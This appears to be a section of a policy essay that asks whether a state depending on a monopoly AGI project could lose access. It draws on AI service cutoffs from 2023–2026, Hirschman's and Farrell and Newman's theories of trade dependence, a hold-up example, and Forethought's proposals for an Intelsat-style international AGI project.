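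## How far do these cases apply to a state that depends on a monopoly project?

Published weights protect a country only if they are good enough for the work it needs done. They would not be good enough under a monopoly project, at least for work where the project had a clear lead, so a dependent state would have to rely on the project to keep serving it. The cutoffs between 2023 and 2026 suggest that this would be risky. But they all took place in a market with several providers, so applying them to a monopoly requires further argument.

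### The argument step by step

1. Providers and governments have withdrawn hosted AI from people who were using it.
2. They could do this because the model ran on servers that the provider controlled, and customers had no contract or other protection strong enough to stop them.
3. A monopoly project would also keep its model on its own servers, so it could withdraw access just as easily.
4. At some point the project, or a government with power over it, might well want to cut off a particular dependent state, or might do so as a side effect of something else.
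5. The dependent state would have no adequate substitute and no reliable way to prevent the cutoff.
6. So the dependent state's access would be insecure.

"Insecure" here means that someone else could end the access and that the state would suffer badly if they did, whether or not a cutoff is likely. In the same sense, a tenant's home is insecure if her landlord can evict her tomorrow, even if he likes her.

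The cases are good evidence that access can end suddenly and that standard contracts don't prevent it. A monopoly project could do the same to a dependent state almost by definition, because such a state has no copy of the weights. The cases are weaker evidence about whether the project would ever want to. They also can't show how badly a cutoff would hurt a state with no substitute, because the customers in every case had something else to use.

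### Rivals and friends

Even if a cutoff is feasible, it may not happen to a given state, because a provider might readily cut off its government's rivals but never its friends. In the table below, a rival is a country that the provider's government treats as an adversary, and a friend is an ally or partner.

| Case | A cutoff is feasible | A provider will use one on rivals | A provider will use one on friends |
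|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Moderate support: OpenAI blocked a whole country, but VPNs still worked | None | None: Italy's own regulator caused it |
| OpenAI's block, 2024 | Moderate: direct traffic stopped, but Azure stayed open | Strong, although OpenAI had only tolerated the access | None |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | Moderate: Trae lost Claude, but staff at other Chinese firms found ways round | Strong: customers who had kept to the terms lost the service | Weak: firms in friendly Singapore lost it because of their Chinese owners |
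| Microsoft and an Israeli defence unit, 2025 | Strong, for one customer | None | Moderate: a company acted against part of a friendly state over its conduct |
| US order of 12 June 2026 | Very strong: two models stopped worldwide within hours | Weak: Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia | Strong that friends can lose access, weak that anyone was aiming at them |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, from 26 June 2026 | Strong | None | Moderate: allies stayed cut off when the law no longer required it |

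A cutoff is clearly feasible. The evidence about rivals is also strong, although OpenAI and Google kept selling to Chinese-owned firms in Singapore that Anthropic had barred.

The evidence about cutoffs of friendly countries is the thinnest, and it matters most to the countries likely to depend on an American project. Christakis doubts that allies were the target in June. He cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the abilities the document described. If they were right, Britain and India lost access to two models partly by mistake, and a dependent state can do little to guard against another government's mistakes.

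A state that depends on a monopoly project could therefore lose access even if the project never became hostile to it, because the project or its government might act hastily for reasons unrelated to that state.

### Why the cases may exaggerate the danger

Most countries have kept their service, and all the known changes to OpenAI's list have added countries. The June order cut off America's allies from two models but did not affect the rest of their access.

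It is hard to estimate a yearly risk from this record because the June order can be counted as one cutoff or as well over a hundred. It was a single decision, which suggests that cutoffs of friendly countries are rare, but in one evening it took Fable 5 from every country that Anthropic served. Counting by country is misleading if it suggests a hundred separate disputes, but it does show that many dependent states could lose access together, leaving them no unaffected neighbour to share access with them.

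Providers also want revenue, and most would avoid a loss like the one Anthropic expected from its ownership rule. Governments care about sales too. AI Frontiers points out that the US government let Nvidia sell chips to China because China was such an important market. If a rival can get that treatment, a friendly country with a large market should have some protection against a cutoff, though a small country would have much less.

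A monopoly project could have its own reasons to keep outsiders happy. Forethought, a research organisation, sketches a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal the weights, spy on the project or race to build their own AGI. A project that followed this advice would hesitate to cut off a state that could still do any of those things. But this protection would weaken as the project pulled ahead, because a state with no hope of catching up has little to threaten it with.

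### Why they may understate it

In June 2026, developers switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and kept working at the same pace. But a state that depends on a monopoly project would have to fall back on whatever existed before the project moved far ahead, or on models the project allowed others to build.

Competition also helped Anthropic argue its case, because the company could point to other models on sale with the same abilities. A monopoly project would have no comparable model to point to. If someone got past its safeguards, officials could truthfully say that the resulting abilities were available nowhere else, which would strengthen their case for switching it off.

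In June, Anthropic and outside security experts publicly objected to the cutoff. Such objections might be less likely in a national project, because the people who understood the model best might work for the government that had ordered the cutoff, and outsiders might never learn what the evidence was.

The project might not need paying customers either. Today's companies depend on sales to pay for their computers, but taxpayers could fund a government project. An AGI of the kind Forethought describes could also earn money directly, for example by designing and selling drugs, without letting anyone else use the model. And if computing power were scarce, chips used to answer a foreign ministry's questions would be unavailable for the project's own research. This is speculative, since a project could have plenty of chips and still want the money. But revenue is one of the main reasons to expect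 today's providers to keep serving foreigners, and it may not apply to a monopoly project.

### Why a good service gives its provider power

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of the theory for ordinary trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He described one way a government can use trade to gain power over other countries, which he called the influence effect. A country gains influence over another when it can interrupt trade that the other relies on. Its influence grows with how much the dependent country gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be for that country to adjust to losing it.

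Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In the 1930s Germany became the main buyer of the region's crops, often at good prices. Bulgaria could not easily have sold its crops elsewhere, while Germany could manage without them. The economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in March 2026 that Hirschman's book "sank like a stone" when it appeared, but that its ideas have come back strongly.

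Applied to AI, the influence effect means that the better and cheaper the project's service is, the more power the project has over its users. A dependent state that used the service for life-saving medical advice would lose more from a cutoff than one that used it to draft press releases. Generous terms would not reduce this power, and might increase it by encouraging the state to give up its alternatives.

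In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his younger self for being too gloomy and neglecting the ways in which dependent countries escape. A dominant country has many partners and may pay little attention to any one of them, whereas the dependent country thinks about the relationship constantly and works hard to loosen it. This is a fair description of Canada and the EU since June 2026. That effort would help less against a monopoly project, because it doesn't produce a second supplier when nobody else knows how to build the product.

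The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) look at networks instead of pairs of countries. They argue that global networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state can use a hub in two ways. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could see every inmate), or it can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs legal or physical control over the hub, and domestic institutions that let it use that control.

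On their account, the United States could gather information from the internet's hubs in 2019 but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut other countries off from two AI models, on disputed legal grounds. A government that owned a monopoly project would not need export law to stop its own staff from serving a country.

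A state that used the project's model would be exposed to the panopticon effect, because its questions would go to servers that another government could search. If a ministry asked how to defend a port, or how large a tariff its farmers could survive, that government might learn what the ministry feared most, and so which threat would work best, before the two countries had begun to disagree.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI less well in one respect. Hubs are hard to leave because everyone has to leave together. A bank that quits the main payment network loses its connection to all the banks still on it, but a hospital can change AI models even if no other hospital does. Today's AI providers therefore have a weaker hold on their customers than a financial hub does. A monopoly project would have a strong hold because there would be nobody else to buy from. Farrell and Newman treat that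 as a separate and older kind of dependence, closer to the kind Hirschman described.

Using a hub for coercion is known as "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can use its place in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others". By that definition, the June order was not a weapon against allies, because nobody asked them for anything. But the officials who made it and the allies both learned how dependent the allies were.

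### The hold-up problem

A project could also exploit a dependent state without cutting it off. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one side has to make an investment that is worth much less outside their relationship, and the other side can change the terms afterwards.

Suppose a country could save $15 billion by spending $10 billion to rebuild its health service around the project's model. The project offers access for $2 billion, so the country expects to come out $3 billion ahead. Once the country has spent the $10 billion, the project raises its fee to $14 billion. The country can't get its $10 billion back, so it does better to pay the fee and save $15 billion than to refuse. It ends up $9 billion worse off than if it had never started.

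A contract that fixed the price would help if someone could enforce it, but it couldn't easily cover every way of making the service worse, such as slower answers or a longer wait for each new version. A country that expected this might decide not to rebuild its health service. Both sides would then lose, so a sensible provider may want to limit its own freedom to raise the price or degrade the service.

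None of the cutoffs in this period was a hold-up of this kind, and no provider is known to have threatened a country in order to charge it more. With several competitors on the market, such a threat would mostly have driven customers away. The hold-up problem is therefore a reason to expect new trouble under a monopoly, and the record of cutoffs couldn't have revealed it. A provider that exploits its customers in this way wants to keep them, so it might have an excellent record of uninterrupted service.

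### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on having a substitute. Suppose hosted AI is worth $100 billion a year to a country, and that each year there is a 5 percent chance that the country loses access. Its chance of getting through one year without a cutoff is 0.95, and its chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So it has about a 60 percent chance of ten unbroken years, and a 40 percent chance of at least one cutoff.

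The country's average yearly loss from cutoffs is the yearly chance of one, multiplied by what the country loses per year while it lasts, multiplied by how many years it lasts. If the country can switch to a competitor that is almost as good, it might lose $10 billion a year for the three months that switching takes. In billions of dollars:

0.05 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.125

If there is no competitor, it might lose $90 billion a year for three years, until the project relents or the country builds something of its own:

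0.05 × 90 × 3 = 13.5

The average loss rises from $125 million to $13.5 billion a year, although the chance of a cutoff hasn't changed. It is 108 times as large because $90 billion is nine times $10 billion and the loss lasts twelve times as long.

Even the larger figure is no reason to refuse the service, which still brings the country $100 billion a year against an average loss of $13.5 billion. The same calculation also gives the value of a fallback. If published models and staff who could work without the project would cut the loss during a cutoff from $90 billion a year to $40 billion, they would save an average of $7.5 billion a year (0.05 × $50 billion × 3). The country should be willing to pay up to that much each year to keep them, even though they would sit idle in most years.

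The $90 billion might be too low. A country that had dismissed its translators and stopped maintaining its old tax software could end up worse off after losing AI than it was before AI arrived. Its loss would then be more than the $100 billion that the service had brought.

A steady 5 percent risk is also unrealistic. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in each of nine quiet years and 41 percent in one year of crisis. The average is still 5 percent, and the chance of ten unbroken years is 0.99⁹ × 0.59, or about 54 percent, which is not very different from before. But most of the risk now falls in the crisis year, when the country may most need the service to fight off a cyberattack or contain an epidemic, so average losses understate the harm.

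The threat of a cutoff can also be enough to win concessions. With no competitor to turn to, the country in the example would lose $90 billion a year for three years, or $270 billion in all. If it thought there was a 20 percent chance that the project would carry out the threat, it could rationally make a concession worth up to $54 billion to avoid the cutoff. With a competitor available, a full cutoff would cost $2.5 billion, and the same threat would justify a concession of only $500 million. The project might not even have to state the threat. AI Frontiers compares access to American AI with the protection of American nuclear weapons, for which dependent countries may also have to give something up. If such threats worked, historians would find few cutoffs and might wrongly conclude that access had been secure.

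### What a joint project would offer outsiders

A project run by several governments might be safer than one that answers to a single government, because its members could bind one another by treaty or outvote a member that wanted a cutoff. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own the world's communications satellites.

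The United States began with about 60 percent of Intelsat's votes, and the rules ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5 percent, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes, so it couldn't make those alone. Intelsat also had rules against price discrimination, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. A similar rule for AI would protect against hold-up, because the project couldn't single out the most dependent country for higher prices.

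Unlike the countries that joined Intelsat, a dependent state by definition has no vote. Forethought's 2026 draft plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" gives more detail on such outsiders. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy their way in. A country that stayed out could still count as "in good standing" if it launched no cyberattacks or other aggression against members and got the project's permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations.

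A country in good standing would get a share of the profits, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and the right to buy API access to the models the project chose to open to others. A country that lost its standing would lose all of this and could not trade in anything related to AI. The profit share couldn't compensate a country for losing API access, because it would lose both at the same time.

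The draft treats a country's standing as a major decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent, so it could block any such decision. The draft doesn't specify whether a vote is needed to remove a country from good standing or to confirm that it has it. If removal takes a vote, US support alone could protect a country from expulsion. If confirmation takes a vote, the United States alone could shut a country out by refusing to agree.

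It also does not list the price, speed or volume of API access among the major decisions. All other decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could apparently change those terms by itself. A country in good standing could still get service that is slow, expensive or a generation behind.

The draft reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Kenya would receive about 0.06 percent, by a rough calculation. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, so Kenya would get some money but hardly any say. Another idea is to leave AGI with private companies and spread their shares widely around the world. That would also give outsiders dividends, which are useful but wouldn't keep a hospital's software running.

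Some of the draft's safeguards are designed to protect the founding countries from one another, and could make outsiders' access less secure. To stop the United States from seizing control, the draft gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres, and splits the encrypted weights so that six of the nine must agree before anyone can decrypt them. If any one founder could use the switches alone, nine governments could each stop the service that a dependent state relied on.

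The treaty would also take away the most obvious substitute for access, which is training one's own large models. An outsider keeps its access only if it gives up training the largest models, and the project can change the limit. A country that complied would avoid a costly race, but it would probably become less able to manage without the project each year. The claim that a dependent state would have no adequate substitute would then be true partly because of the treaty.

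The history of SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, suggests how far joint ownership might protect outsiders. SWIFT is a cooperative of the institutions that use it. European and American banks built it in the 1970s because they worried about depending on a system owned by the New York bank that later became Citibank. Farrell and Newman write that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT to shut others out as long as they agreed. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU ordered it to. In 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again. European governments wanted to keep trade with Iran going, but shared ownership had not given them a working veto.

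A joint project would probably be harder to turn against an outside state, but only if some members were friendly to that state. It might do little to prevent sudden cutoffs in an emergency, since governments facing a dangerous flaw in the model could switch it off first and argue later. Forethought's 2025 report leaves both benefit sharing and enforcement for future work, including whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

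The promises in the 2026 draft would also be temporary, since members would replace the interim arrangement it describes within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat also began with interim terms, and its renegotiation favored America's partners by capping the US share of the votes at 40 percent from 1973. Intelsat's members had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An AGI project's lead might grow instead, and countries that had stopped training large models in return for access would have less to offer in the second negotiation than in the first.
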